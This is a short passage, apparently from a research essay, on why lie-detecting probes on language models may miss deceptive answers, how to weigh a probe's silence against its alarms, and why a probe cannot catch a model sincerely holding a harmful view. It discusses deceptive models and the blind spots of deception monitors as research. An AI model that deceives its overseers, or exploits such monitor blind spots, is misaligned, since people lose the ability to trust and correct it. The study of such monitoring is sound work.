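Recall could be low because different lies share no internal signal. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack but may have no internal feature for it, because its search finds the move anew each time. A model's deceptive answers might likewise come from separate computations, in which case a probe trained on some of them would miss the others.

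An expressive probe's silence can be better evidence than a linear probe's, though its alarms are weaker evidence about the model. But its silence is weak evidence if the probe lacked suitable training data, and the probe should first catch known lies of the same kind in the same model. Even a perfect lie detector would stay silent about a model that sincerely holds a harmful view. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) examines this case.
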